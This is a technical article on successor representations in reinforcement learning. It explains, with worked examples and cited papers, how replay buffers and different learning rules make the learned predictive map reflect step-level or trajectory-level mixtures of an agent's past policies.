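# Successor representations as mixtures of past policies under experience replay

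## Predictive maps, policies and replay buffers

A successor representation (SR), or predictive map, is a table an agent can learn of how often it can expect to visit each situation in the future. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward how to act. The table has one row for each situation the agent can start in and one column for each situation it can visit, and early visits count for more than late ones. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews the SR's use both as an engineering tool and as a model of brain function.

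A predictive map describes a particular policy. If an agent learns the map from stored experience, or while its policy is still changing, the map can match a mixture of the agent's past policies, and possibly no single policy it ever had. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule.

### The map and its formula

The standard setting is an environment with a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s' with a fixed probability T(s'|s,a), whatever happened earlier. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Averaging the environment's transition probabilities over the policy's choices gives a single matrix of state-to-state probabilities:

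P(s,s') = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s'|s,a)

P depends on both the environment and the agent. Two agents in the same building have different P if they walk through it differently.

One more ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A visit t steps ahead counts γ^t. The SR is then the expected discounted number of visits to s' by an agent that starts in s and follows π:

M(s,s') = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s') | s_0 = s ], with t running from 0 upwards,

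where 1(·) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise.

The formula for the whole table takes two steps. The probability of being in s' exactly t steps after s is the corresponding entry of P^t, the matrix P multiplied by itself t times. So M = I + γP + γ²P² + …, where the identity matrix I stands for the visit the agent is making right now. Multiplying this series by γP gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves M − γPM = I, and therefore

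M = (I − γP)^-1.

Each row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ), so when γ = 0.9 the discounted visits in each row total ten. Changing the policy can change how those visits are distributed among the states, but not their total.

M as defined above counts the present state as a visit. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman use the same convention in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, as do Vértes and Sahani (2019) in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*. Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state, as does Murphy (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning*, so their formula is P(I − γP)^-1. Multiplying their table by γ and adding I gives M.

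The map's practical appeal lies in what it does for values. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. If w lists the reward in each state, then

V = Mw,

because each expected visit to a state brings in that state's reward. An agent that has M can revalue every state as soon as the rewards change, with one multiplication and no simulation of the future. Changes to the environment's layout are harder to absorb. M has compressed the individual transitions into totals, so a newly blocked door alters many entries, and the agent has to relearn them.

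Dayan (1993) introduced the SR in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. In the abstract, he gave its purpose as generalisation rather than quick revaluation. He wanted to determine how far experience in one state should inform estimates for another, and proposed that this should depend on how similar the states' successors are. Vértes and Sahani illustrate the argument with two spots on either side of a wall, which have nearly the same coordinates but may have very different values because the paths that lead on from them differ. Gershman, Moore and colleagues describe Dayan's aim in the same way in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*. Carvalho and colleagues instead present the SR as a solution to transfer between tasks, which fits later researchers' use of it better than it fits the 1993 abstract.

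### One corridor, three policies

A corridor with three states in a row, A, B and C, shows how much M depends on the policy. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. With γ = 0.5, each row of M sums to 2. The table gives the expected discounted visits to A, B and C, in that order, under three policies.

| Starting state | Always right | Always left | Fair coin at every step |
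|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 1.47, 0.4, 0.13 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 |
| C | 0, 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.13, 0.4, 1.47 |

The corridor is the same in all three columns, but an agent in B has no expected visits to A if it always walks right and one if it always walks left. Carvalho and colleagues make the same comparison in a larger maze. From one starting square, the expected occupancy of a distant square on the shortest route to the goal is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one. For squares off that route, expected occupancy drops to zero under the optimal policy.

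Values also depend on the policy. Suppose the agent has learned the map for "always right" and a reward of 1 then appears in A. V = Mw gives B a value of 0, although the reward is one step away. This is correct for an agent that keeps walking right but wrong for one about to turn round, since B is worth 1 under "always left". Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that after a change of reward the values still belong to the old policy, though they will usually be a good first guess. In the corridor, the values are useful because they rank A above C. An agent in B that compared its two neighbours would therefore turn left, although its map would remain the one for "always right".

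### Learning one row at a time

An agent rarely knows P, so it usually has to estimate M from the states it visits rather than compute it by inverting a matrix. There are two basic ways to do this.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the map after every single transition. When the agent has moved from s to s', it changes its estimate M̂ of row s, for every column j, by

M̂(s,j) ← M̂(s,j) + η [ 1(s = j) + γM̂(s',j) − M̂(s,j) ].

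The term 1(s = j) counts the agent's current visit to s when s is j. The term γM̂(s',j) is the agent's current estimate of future visits to j from s', discounted by one step. Their sum is the target, and subtracting the old estimate M̂(s,j) from it gives the TD error, which here measures error in predicting future states rather than reward. The learning rate η sets what fraction of this error the agent corrects in each update; Stachenfeld and colleagues use 0.1 in most of their simulations.

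Bootstrapping, which uses the current estimate for the next state as part of the target, spreads information slowly between states. In the corridor example, an agent walks right, starting with a table in which every state predicts only itself. The first step from A to B changes row A from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.05, 0). The entry for C stays at 0 because it is still 0 in row B. The step from B to C then raises the entry for C in row B to 0.05. The entry for C in row A changes only on the second run from A, when it rises to 0.0025, while its true value is 0.5. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern on a simulated track of four sections, where the diagonal entries settle first and those for more distant pairs follow one after another.

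Monte Carlo learning does without the borrowed estimate. The agent records a run, adds up the discounted visits that actually followed s, and moves row s towards that total:

M̂(s,j) ← M̂(s,j) + η [ Σ_k γ^k · 1(s_{t+k} = j) − M̂(s,j) ],

where t is the moment at which the agent was in s. For a long run A, B, C, C, C and so on, the target for row A is (1, 0.5, 0.5), and a single update with η = 0.1 already raises the entry for C to 0.05. The price is that the agent has to wait until the run is over, or at least until further visits hardly count, and that under a random policy the target varies from run to run. Intermediate methods exist. Bono and colleagues work with a family called TD(λ), in which λ = 0 is the one-step rule above and λ = 1 is Monte Carlo.

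Under a fixed policy, TD and Monte Carlo learning converge to the same M, given enough data and a suitably shrinking learning rate. The difference between them matters once the policy changes. A TD update combines one observed step with the table's estimate of what follows, which was shaped by earlier runs, perhaps under other policies. A Monte Carlo target takes the whole future from one recorded run.

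Both methods extend beyond small tables. In a large or continuous environment a column for every state is impractical, so researchers describe each state by a short list of features φ(s), such as "a wall is ahead" or "food is in view", and predict those. The successor features of a state are the expected discounted sum of the features the agent will meet under its policy, ψ(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) | s_0 = s ]. If each state has exactly one feature, its own label, ψ is simply a row of M. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, the value of a state is the same weighted sum of its successor features. The TD update also keeps its form, with φ(s) in place of 1(s = j). Successor features therefore depend on the policy just as M does. (Formulas need some care here. Murphy defines successor features from the next state onward, but the matrix formula he then gives counts the present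 one.)

### Learning from stored experience

Many agents store past transitions in a replay buffer and draw training samples from it. In a typical algorithm from Murphy, the agent adds one entry at every time step, recording what it observed, the action it took, the reward it received and what it observed next. It then draws a random batch of entries and uses them to update its predictions. The TD rule above needs only s and s' from each entry. Monte Carlo learning also needs what came after s', which a single transition does not include, so the buffer must preserve whole runs, or at least the order of the steps.

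A small learning rate may be one reason to reuse old data. At η = 0.1, a single update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and its target, so even with a fixed target the agent would need 22 updates to close nine-tenths of it. Visiting the same state 22 more times can be slow or, for a robot, expensive, whereas replaying stored transitions takes only computation. Sampling transitions at random also breaks up the long stretches of similar states that an agent meets when it learns from its steps in order, which makes training steadier when one neural network supplies all the predictions.

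Memory is finite, so the buffer must eventually delete old transitions. The simplest scheme is first in, first out, where each new transition overwrites the oldest once the buffer is full. A full buffer with room for N transitions therefore holds the last N steps. If the agent draws one batch of B transitions per step, with every entry equally likely, each transition is drawn B times on average before it is overwritten, whatever the size of the buffer. Because deletion depends only on age, a transition that the agent's current policy could never produce stays as long as any other.

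Learning is on-policy when the data come from the policy the agent is learning about, and off-policy when they come from a different policy. Q-learning, the standard off-policy example, estimates the value of each action in each state. Its target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent took there. Murphy states that on-policy methods cannot use replay buffers, and for one such method he runs several copies of the environment in parallel to get enough fresh data.

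The policy affects the TD update for M only through which s' followed s in the data, since the rule has no explicit policy term. When the rule is applied to the agent's latest steps under a stable policy, it is on-policy, and the map comes to describe that policy. The rule can also be applied to old transitions, and it will still produce a table that looks like a predictive map.

How many policies old those transitions are depends on how quickly the agent's policy changes. If an agent revises its policy every 10,000 steps, a full buffer of 100,000 steps holds transitions from ten or eleven policies. The mixture can be much finer, since many leading algorithms collect their data with a continuously improving policy (Igl, 2020, *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). For any one state, the buffer may then contain choices from early in training alongside very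 recent ones, and their overall frequencies (the buffer policy) need not match what the agent would do now. This raises the question of which policy's future the map predicts.

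## The policy that a replay buffer adds up to

An agent that learns its successor representation (SR) from uniformly replayed transitions with the one-step TD rule ends up with the SR of the buffer policy. In each state, the buffer policy is the average of the agent's past policies, weighted by how often the agent visited that state under each one.

### Counting the choices in each state

Suppose a buffer holds transitions from several policies π_1, π_2 and so on, and let n_i(s) be the number of stored visits that policy i made to state s. On each of those visits the agent chose action a with probability π_i(a|s), so policy i should have contributed about n_i(s)π_i(a|s) choices of a. Adding up these contributions and dividing by all the stored visits to s gives the buffer policy, μ:

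μ(a|s) = Σ_i n_i(s) π_i(a|s) / Σ_i n_i(s).

Suppose an agent can go left or right at a fork. Its old policy went left with probability 0.9, and its current policy goes left with probability 0.1. If the buffer holds 1,000 visits to the fork, 800 of them from the old policy, it should contain about 720 left turns by the old policy and 20 by the current one. So μ(left) = 0.74, which differs from the probability under either policy.

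The agent could follow μ by sampling one of its past policies in each state, taking one action from it, and sampling again in the next state. The probability of sampling a policy would be proportional to its stored visits to the current state. Because the agent would resample at every step, the SR of μ is a step-level blend of the past policies.

The formula gives expected frequencies, but the actual frequencies in a buffer vary by chance. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a policy that picks between two actions with equal probability. In a finite batch, one action may occur twice as often as the other, and TD learning then gives twice the weight to the updates that follow it. A map can therefore misrepresent a policy slightly even if that policy alone filled the buffer.

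### Where the TD updates settle

Suppose now that the buffer stays fixed while the agent replays it many times. Let P̂(s,s') be the share of stored transitions out of s that led to s'. Uniform replay picks each stored transition equally often, so the average change to an entry of row s, per update of that row, is

η [ 1(s = j) + γ Σ_s' P̂(s,s') M̂(s',j) − M̂(s,j) ].

The table stops drifting when the bracket is zero for every s and j. For the table as a whole this means M̂ = I + γP̂M̂, and so

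M̂ = (I − γP̂)^-1.

Only one table satisfies this equation, and the updates lead towards it. Each error in the average target is γ times an average of errors in the rows for the next states, so the largest error in the target is at most γ times the largest error in the table. Individual samples still make the entries fluctuate, so the learning rate has to shrink for the table to converge.

It remains to show that P̂ belongs to μ. Each stored transition combines the agent's choice with the environment's response, so

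P̂(s,s') = Σ_a μ(a|s) T̂(s'|s,a),

where T̂ is the frequency with which action a in state s led to s'. All the past policies acted in the same environment, so with enough data T̂ approaches the true probabilities T. P̂ then approaches the transition matrix of an agent that follows μ, and the table approaches the SR of μ. (The argument does assume that the buffer also holds a transition out of every state it leads into. A state without one keeps its initial row, and the error spreads to the states before it.)

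Pavse and colleagues proved that one-step TD learning, run repeatedly over a fixed batch, converges to the exact value function of the empirical policy in the empirical environment. Their proof assumes that the policy under evaluation also collected the data, but the plain update uses only the transitions, so the same batch gives the same limit whichever policy collected it. The result also applies to each column of the SR, because column j is the value function for a reward of 1 in state j and 0 everywhere else.

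In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) write the transition matrix of a mixture of policies as an average of the separate policies' matrices, with different weights in each state. They say that TD learning on the mixed data approximates the SR of the mixture policy. Methods that sample a future state from the same recorded trajectory instead approximate an average of the separate policies' SRs.

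For the fork, let γ = 0.9 and suppose an agent stays in whichever arm it enters. The table gives the expected discounted visits to each arm, starting from the fork.

| Policy | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Current policy | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Buffer policy | 6.66 | 2.34 |

The agent is about to turn right nine times out of ten, yet its map puts 74% of the visits beyond the fork in the left arm. If a reward of 1 appeared in the right arm, the map would value the fork at 2.34 when it is worth 8.1 under the current policy. (With a single decision, an 80:20 average of the two policies' maps gives the same numbers. The two kinds of blend can come apart once one decision follows another.)

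All this holds for a map from states to states, whose update has no policy term. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a version that also takes an action as input. This version samples transitions from a replay buffer but bootstraps from the best action in the next state, so its predictions do not follow μ.

### Old policies weigh most where the agent has stopped going

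The weights n_i(s) differ from state to state, so a buffer with equal amounts of old and new data does not produce a map that weights the two policies equally in every state. Suppose the buffer holds 100 episodes from an old policy and 100 from the current one. Each episode starts at a fork between a left and a right room, and each room has an upper and a lower door. The old policy goes left with probability 0.9 and, in either room, takes the upper door with probability 0.9. The current policy does each of these with probability 0.1.

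| State | Old visits | New visits | Weight of old policy | Buffer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 100 | 100 | 50% | left 0.50 |
| Left room | 90 | 10 | 90% | upper door 0.82 |
| Right room | 10 | 90 | 10% | upper door 0.18 |

The current policy would take the upper door with probability 0.1 in both rooms. In the right room, where the agent spends most of its time, the map's probability is close, at 0.18. In the left room, which the agent enters in one episode out of ten, it is far off, at 0.82. If the agent never entered the left room under the current policy, all the stored transitions out of that room would come from the old policy for as long as the buffer kept them.

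So the successor representation reflects old policies most in the states the agent no longer visits. The agent seldom needs predictions from a room it avoids, but it will need them if something forces it back there. Bootstrapping also spreads those predictions to other states. In this example, the fork's row gives the left room a weight of 0.5, so old habits in the left room affect the predictions for the fork, where every episode begins.

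Each past policy is weighted by how often it visited a state, not by how many episodes it ran. A policy that wanders back and forth through a room adds a visit each time, and an untrained agent may do this often. If the old policy needed 200 steps to reach a goal and the new one needs 20, then after equal numbers of episodes the buffer holds ten old steps for every new one.

The visits are also undiscounted. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that data collection does not involve the discount factor, so a visit on step 200 counts the same in the dataset as a visit on step 1. They also treat a dataset from several policies as equivalent to data from one mixture policy, as in the derivation above.

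### Twenty-five policies in one buffer

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same mixture for a working algorithm, AWR. In each iteration, AWR collects new runs with the current policy and adds them to a first-in, first-out buffer. It fits a value function to everything in the buffer, then fits a new policy to the stored actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than the value function predicted.

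In their appendix B, Peng and colleagues start from a buffer that mixes whole trajectories and derive the action frequencies it implies in each state:

μ(a|s) = Σ_i w_i d_i(s) π_i(a|s) / Σ_i w_i d_i(s).

Here w_i is the probability of selecting policy i, and d_i(s) measures how much time that policy spends in s. The product w_i d_i(s) plays the same role as the count n_i(s). AWR penalises a new policy for straying from μ. The AWR paper describes the visit weighting as a benefit because it ties the new policy to an old one only in states that the old one was likely to visit.

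Their theory discounts visits, but their implementation samples the buffer uniformly, which they found effective and simpler. This choice can change the blend considerably. Suppose γ = 0.99 and two policies visit a state equally often, the old one after 200 steps and the new one after 20. Uniform sampling gives the new policy half the weight in that state, while the discounted formula gives it 86%. For a map learned by uniform replay, the correct weights come from the undiscounted visit counts.

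In AWR, a full replay buffer mixes data from about 25 successive policies, because the algorithm collects about 2,000 samples per iteration and stores the latest 50,000. Peng and colleagues also tried buffers of 5,000, 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 samples, which at the same rate would hold data from as few as two or three policies or as many as about 250. Small buffers could make training unstable, perhaps because the agent overfitted to the limited data. Training looked steadier with larger buffers but could also progress more slowly.

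Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR) attributes the slower progress with larger buffers to μ, the mixture of past policies in the buffer. A larger buffer keeps old data for more iterations, so μ changes more slowly, and the penalty for departing from μ then slows the policy too. This is a plausible reading of the learning curves, but the experiment compared performance, not μ. AWR also learns values and a policy rather than a successor representation (SR), so it illustrates what buffers contain but cannot confirm what an SR trained on them converges to.

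Later work, such as *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still treats the replay buffer as a distribution over trajectories from a mixture of past policies. *Policy as Data* (2026) also learns a policy by regression on replayed data, and it lists drift from stale replay as one of its sources of error.

### Replaying some transitions more often

Many agents do not replay uniformly. In prioritised replay, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, introduced, the agent prefers transitions with large TD errors. It draws transition i with probability

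P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α,

where in the simplest version p_i is the size of the transition's last TD error plus a small constant. The exponent α sets the strength of the preference, and α = 0 restores uniform replay. Schaul and colleagues warn that prioritising changes the solution the estimates converge to, even under a fixed policy. They compensate by multiplying each update by (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions. The compensation is complete at β = 1, but they raise β to 1 only by the end of learning.

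Much of this reweighting is harmless for a tabular map. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) splits prioritised replay into choosing a group of transitions and choosing one transition within it. Its groups are state-action pairs, but the split holds for any fixed grouping, and for a state-to-state SR the group is the state. If the agent replays every transition from one state ten times as often, that state's row gets ten times as many updates with the same average target. The table still settles at the SR of μ, as long as every state keeps some chance of replay. Favouring some transitions within a state, however, changes the frequencies P̂ and therefore the policy that the map describes.

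The fork shows how far this can go. Let q be the probability of a left turn that the map implies, and suppose that the rows for the two arms have already settled. The fork's row then lies between two targets, one for each turn. The error after a left turn is proportional to 1 − q and the error after a right turn to q, so the rarer turn produces the larger error and the agent replays it more often than its share. Without compensation, and with priorities always up to date, the updates balance when

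0.74 (1 − q)^(1+α) = 0.26 q^(1+α).

With α = 0, this again implies a 0.74 probability of a left turn. With α = 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose for this version, the implied probability drops to 0.66. Adding their initial compensation of β = 0.4 raises it to 0.68, and full compensation returns it to 0.74.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pan, Mei and colleagues, 2020) derives the same kind of distortion in a different way. It shows that, in supervised learning, sampling by error with a squared loss is equivalent to sampling uniformly with a cubic loss. Minimising the cubic loss at the fork gives q = 0.63, as does the balance equation for α = 1. Real buffers will depart from these figures because the agent updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. The paper lists the resulting outdated priorities as a limitation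 of the method.

At this fork, prioritising moves the map towards the current policy, but only because the current policy's favourite turn is still rare in the buffer. Once new visits make up 80% of the total, μ(left) is 0.26, and the same preference with α = 0.6 pushes the implied probability up to 0.34, back towards the old policy. Prioritised replay favours surprising transitions whatever their age. (The exception is a brand-new transition, which Schaul and colleagues give the highest priority so that the agent replays it at least once.)

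In a random environment, the distortion also affects how often the agent replays each outcome. If an action occasionally makes the agent slip, and slips produce large errors, the agent replays slips too often and T̂ no longer approaches T. The map may then not match the SR of any policy in the real environment. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof measured how much such distortion harms the performance of agents that learn values. In a slippery gridworld with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 300 in the holes, agents with prioritised replay reached the goal in 62% of late evaluations, compared with 86% for agents without it. Agents using a method that selects a group by priority and then picks uniformly within it reached the goal in 87%.

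These environments had rare, extreme rewards, where TD errors are an especially poor guide, and tuning narrowed some of the gaps. The remedy should still suit predictive maps. If the groups are states, the agent can concentrate on the states with the largest errors without changing μ.

### When a network replaces the table

A table has a separate row for each state, so the agent can correct one row without overwriting another. A neural network computes every row from the same parameters, and if it cannot fit them all, its fit is best for the states that appear most often in training. For example, the TD loss in Lawson and colleagues weights states by their frequency in the data. Replaying some states more often than others can therefore change what a network learns, even though it does not change the values a table converges to.

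The convergence theorem of Pavse and colleagues covers linear models only if the feature vectors of the states in the batch are linearly independent. This requires at least as many features as there are distinct states in the batch, so the model can assign those states any values a table could. Pavse and colleagues also warn that combining function approximation with off-policy updates can make TD methods like theirs diverge.

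Lawson and colleagues cite a lemma that the mixture policy μ, followed as a single policy, has the same overall occupancy as the set of policies that generated the data. Whole episodes replayed uniformly are therefore on-policy for μ, even though they are off-policy for the current policy. If replay prioritises some states, the replayed data no longer match μ's occupancy.

Shared parameters also blur the visit weighting. In the earlier example, a network that cannot distinguish the left room from the right pools their 200 visits and predicts the upper door with probability 0.5 in both, whereas a table would predict 0.82 and 0.18. A network that can distinguish them may still draw on similar, busier rooms when making predictions for a room the agent no longer visits, so those predictions reflect more recent behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof face the same difficulty in simplified Atari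 games, where they group states by the codes that a separate, frozen network assigns to them. Their correction is exact only at the level of those groups, because states with the same code share action counts even if the agent behaved differently in them.

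## Mixing single steps and mixing whole trajectories

Uniform replay with the one-step TD rule produces a step-level blend, the SR of the buffer policy μ. Learning from whole recorded runs produces a trajectory-level blend, an average of the past policies' own SRs, because each run follows one policy from beginning to end. The two blends agreed at the fork, but they can differ over several decisions. The SR is M = (I − γP)^-1, and averaging the transition matrices P before taking this inverse generally gives a different result from averaging the policies' SRs.

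### Stay or leave

The smallest example has a state where the agent can either stay or leave for good. Let γ = 0.9, and count only the discounted visits to that state. A policy that leaves at once makes one visit, so M = 1. A policy that stays for ever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The average of the two SRs is 5.5. Averaging the policies instead gives an agent that stays with probability 0.5 at every step, and its SR is

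1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82.

This agent has to win a coin toss at every step to stay, so it is still there after ten steps in about 1 in 1,000 episodes. An agent that tosses one coin at the start and sticks to the result is still there in half of its episodes.

The policies can also be averaged in proportion to their discounted visits. The staying policy accounts for 10 of the 11 discounted visits, so the averaged policy stays with probability 10/11. Its SR is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11), which is exactly 5.5.

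A buffer normally gives a different weight, because it counts visits without discounting them. Suppose it holds one episode from each policy, and the staying episode ends at a time limit of T steps. The buffer then contains T stays and one departure, so μ stays with probability T/(T + 1), and one-step TD learning converges to (T + 1)/(1 + 0.1T). With the same two policies, this value is 1.82 for a limit of one step, 5.5 for ten steps and 9.18 for a hundred.

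### The blends agree from the start of an episode

The weight of 10/11 works because of a classical theorem, which *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) restates as Lemma 3.1. If each trajectory in a mixture of policies follows one policy throughout, there is a single Markov policy (one whose actions depend only on the current state) with the same discounted occupancy from the start distribution as the mixture.

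The proof is short. Let d_i(s) be the expected discounted visits to s in an episode under policy i, and p_0(s) the probability of starting there. Every visit is either the start of the episode or follows a visit to some other state (or the same one), so

d_i(s') = p_0(s') + γ Σ_s d_i(s) P_i(s,s').

Now average this equation over the policies, with w_i as the share of episodes that policy i ran. The average occupancy d satisfies the same kind of equation,

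d(s') = p_0(s') + γ Σ_s d(s) P̄(s,s'), where P̄(s,s') = Σ_i w_i d_i(s) P_i(s,s') / d(s).

P̄ is the transition matrix of a single policy that mixes the old policies in proportion to w_i d_i(s). The equation has only one solution for a given P̄, so d must be that policy's occupancy.

Ghugare and colleagues informally describe the averaged policy as drawing a new policy from the overall mixture at every step. Their formula instead weights each policy by how likely it is to have brought the agent to its current state. In the stay-or-leave example, the informal version gives 1.82 and the formula gives 5.5.

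They also call the policy easy to construct in practice by behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to imitate the pooled actions. If the agent samples the stored steps uniformly, cloning produces μ, which has undiscounted weights. The discounted occupancy of μ matches the mixture's exactly in special cases, for example when every policy that visits a state does so at the same time step, because the discount then cancels. Otherwise the match is approximate, and it can be poor when episodes are long.

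μ does reproduce the undiscounted number of visits per episode, provided that episodes end by themselves (the proof is the same with γ = 1). Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) use a version of this result for rewards in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*. They show that replaying some stored trajectories more often than others amounts to training on data from a different behaviour policy, whose expected return from the start is the weighted average of the separate policies' returns. They then give high-return trajectories more weight, so that the implied policy is better than the one that collected the data.

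An agent that replayed its best runs more often would change the policy its map describes in the same way. The theory is most straightforward in deterministic environments. Where outcomes are random, a high return may be due to luck, and Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in which weighting by return biases the estimate. A map learned from such a sample would overrepresent lucky transitions as well as good actions.

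### They can differ from any later state

The theorem concerns visits counted from the start of an episode. A predictive map has a row for every state, including states the agent reaches partway through, and the match can fail in those rows. Ghugare and colleagues prove this in Lemma 4.1 with a five-state environment. Two policies each supply half of the data. One starts in state 2 and goes through state 3 to state 5. The other starts in state 1 and goes through state 3 to state 4. States 4 and 5 are absorbing, so the agent never leaves them.

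No trajectory contains both state 2 and state 4, and collecting more data would not change that. Half of the visits to state 3 led up to state 5 and half led right to state 4, so the averaged policy takes each exit with probability 0.5, regardless of where the agent came from. An agent following this policy from state 2 reaches state 4 half the time. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits to state 4 from state 2 is 4.05 under the averaged policy and 0 in the recorded trajectories.

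(For the joint probability under the averaged policy, the last line of the printed proof has (1 − γ)²/4, but the sum in the line before it comes to γ²(1 − γ)/4. The lemma needs only a value above zero.)

The mismatch doesn't require mixing different tasks. The two policies in this example start from different places, but the mismatch also appears when every episode starts in the same state. Suppose an agent starts in S and can go to A or B. Both lead only to a junction M, from which the agent can go to C or D, where the episode ends. The old policy always went S-A-M-C, the current policy always goes S-B-M-D, and the buffer holds equal numbers of runs from each.

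The step-level blend is the SR of μ, which takes each option with probability 0.5 at S and again at M. The trajectory-level blend averages what followed in the recorded runs. In the row for s, it weights each policy's SR by how often that policy visited s:

Σ_i n_i(s) M_i(s,j) / Σ_i n_i(s).

Monte Carlo learning converges to this if the agent replays all stored visits equally often and kept one policy for the whole of each run, because the target for a visit by policy i is M_i(s,j) on average. The table gives the expected discounted visits to C and D, in that order, with γ = 0.9.

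| Starting state | Step-level blend | Trajectory-level blend | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.3645, 0.3645 | 0.3645, 0.3645 | 0, 0.729 |
| A | 0.405, 0.405 | 0.81, 0 | 0, 0.81 |
| B | 0.405, 0.405 | 0, 0.81 | 0, 0.81 |
| M | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0.9 |

The two blends agree from S, as the theorem implies. Discounting does not change the weights here because both runs visit M at the same time step. The blends also agree from M, where only one step remains. They disagree from A because only the old policy went through A. The trajectory-level blend therefore keeps the old policy's future unchanged and sends every visit to C. The step-level blend uses the row for M, which mixes both policies, so it splits the visits evenly.

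Half of the step-level prediction from A therefore belongs to the route A-M-D, which no policy produced in the buffer. The current policy would take that route if something put the agent in A, so this is the correct half of the prediction. In contrast, neither policy would ever take the full routes S-A-M-D and S-B-M-C from S, yet each has probability 0.25 under μ. These routes do not show up as an error in the row for S because the table adds up visits to each state without recording how the agent got there.

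Neither blend is always closer to the current policy. In A, which the agent has abandoned, the trajectory-level blend is twice as far off as the step-level blend. In B, which only the current policy visits, the trajectory-level blend is exactly right, while the step-level blend assigns half the visits to C because of what an older policy did at the junction. In this example, an agent would do better with whole trajectories if it seldom leaves its current routes, and with single steps if it expects to be diverted from them.

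The step-level blend is the SR of μ, a policy the agent never followed, but the trajectory-level blend in the table isn't the SR of any Markov policy. A leads only to M, so under any policy the entries for C and D in A's row must be 0.9 times those in M's row. That would make both entries 0.405, but the trajectory-level blend has 0.81 and 0. Recovering transition probabilities from it would give a negative probability for a step from A to D. The trajectory-level blend describes an agent that chooses one of its old policies at the start of an episode and remembers the choice.

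That memory affects values. If a reward of 1 appears in D, the trajectory-level blend gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 0.81, although both lead to the same junction. The step-level blend gives both a value of 0.405, which is half the correct figure but doesn't make the agent prefer B because of where it used to go after A.

### Which learning rule gives which blend

Lawson and colleagues derive the difference in general in their appendix F. With W_i as a diagonal matrix of policy i's share of the visits to each state, the step-level blend predicts the state k steps ahead with the kth power of the averaged transition matrix, and the trajectory-level blend with the weighted sum of the separate powers:

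(Σ_i W_i P_i)^k compared with Σ_i W_i (P_i)^k.

The two expressions are the same for k = 1, whatever the weights. For k = 2 with two policies, the step-level expression also contains products in which one policy takes the first step and the other takes the second. Two policies can be assigned to ten steps in 1,024 ways, only two of which use the same policy throughout. The step-level blend includes all 1,024, though any that require a policy to act in a state it never visited have zero weight.

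Visits two or more steps ahead make up a fraction γ² of each row's total, so the blends can differ in up to 81% of the total at γ = 0.9 and 98% at γ = 0.99. How much they actually differ depends on the policies. If the past policies choose the same actions from some state onwards, the blends match from there. They stay close if the agent's path gives little information about which policy it was following.

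Lawson and colleagues compare four training objectives for neural networks on this point. All of them learn an encoding of states from stored trajectories.

- TD-SR is a bootstrapped objective that trains on single transitions.
- TRA (temporal representation alignment) is a contrastive method, meaning that it learns to tell real pairs from random ones. A real pair is a state and a later state from the same trajectory.
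- BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) predicts the encoding of the next state.
- BYOL-γ, which the paper introduces, predicts the encoding of a later state in the same trajectory. It picks the gap at random, with probabilities that shrink by a factor of γ per step.

| Objective | Data from one policy | Data from several policies |
|---|---|---|
| TD-SR | that policy's SR | step-level blend |
| TRA | that policy's SR | trajectory-level blend |
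| BYOL-γ | that policy's SR | trajectory-level blend |
| BYOL | next-step probabilities | next-step probabilities of the average policy |

TD-SR and TRA learn these quantities divided by how common the later state is in the data. BYOL and BYOL-γ are named for bootstrapping because they use a network's own encodings as its targets. But BYOL-γ takes the later state from a recorded run, so it mixes policies as Monte Carlo learning does. A multi-step form of TD-SR approaches the contrastive objective as the number of recorded steps grows.

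The proof for BYOL-γ also relies on the strong assumptions of linear encodings, a uniform distribution over states and symmetric dynamics, in which a step from s to s' is as likely as a step back. The one-way routes from S to C and D violate the symmetry assumption. The step-level result for TD-SR is easier to trust because its objective is trained on shuffled single transitions, which contain no information about which policy took the previous step.

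Each real pair in TRA comes from a single trajectory, but the random states used for contrast come from the whole dataset. If one run goes from a to b and another from b to c, then a and c occur together only as a random pair, and training pushes their encodings apart. Lawson and colleagues call this pessimism about connections between policies. BYOL-γ has no random pairs, so it does not push a and c apart, though it also learns nothing about them directly.

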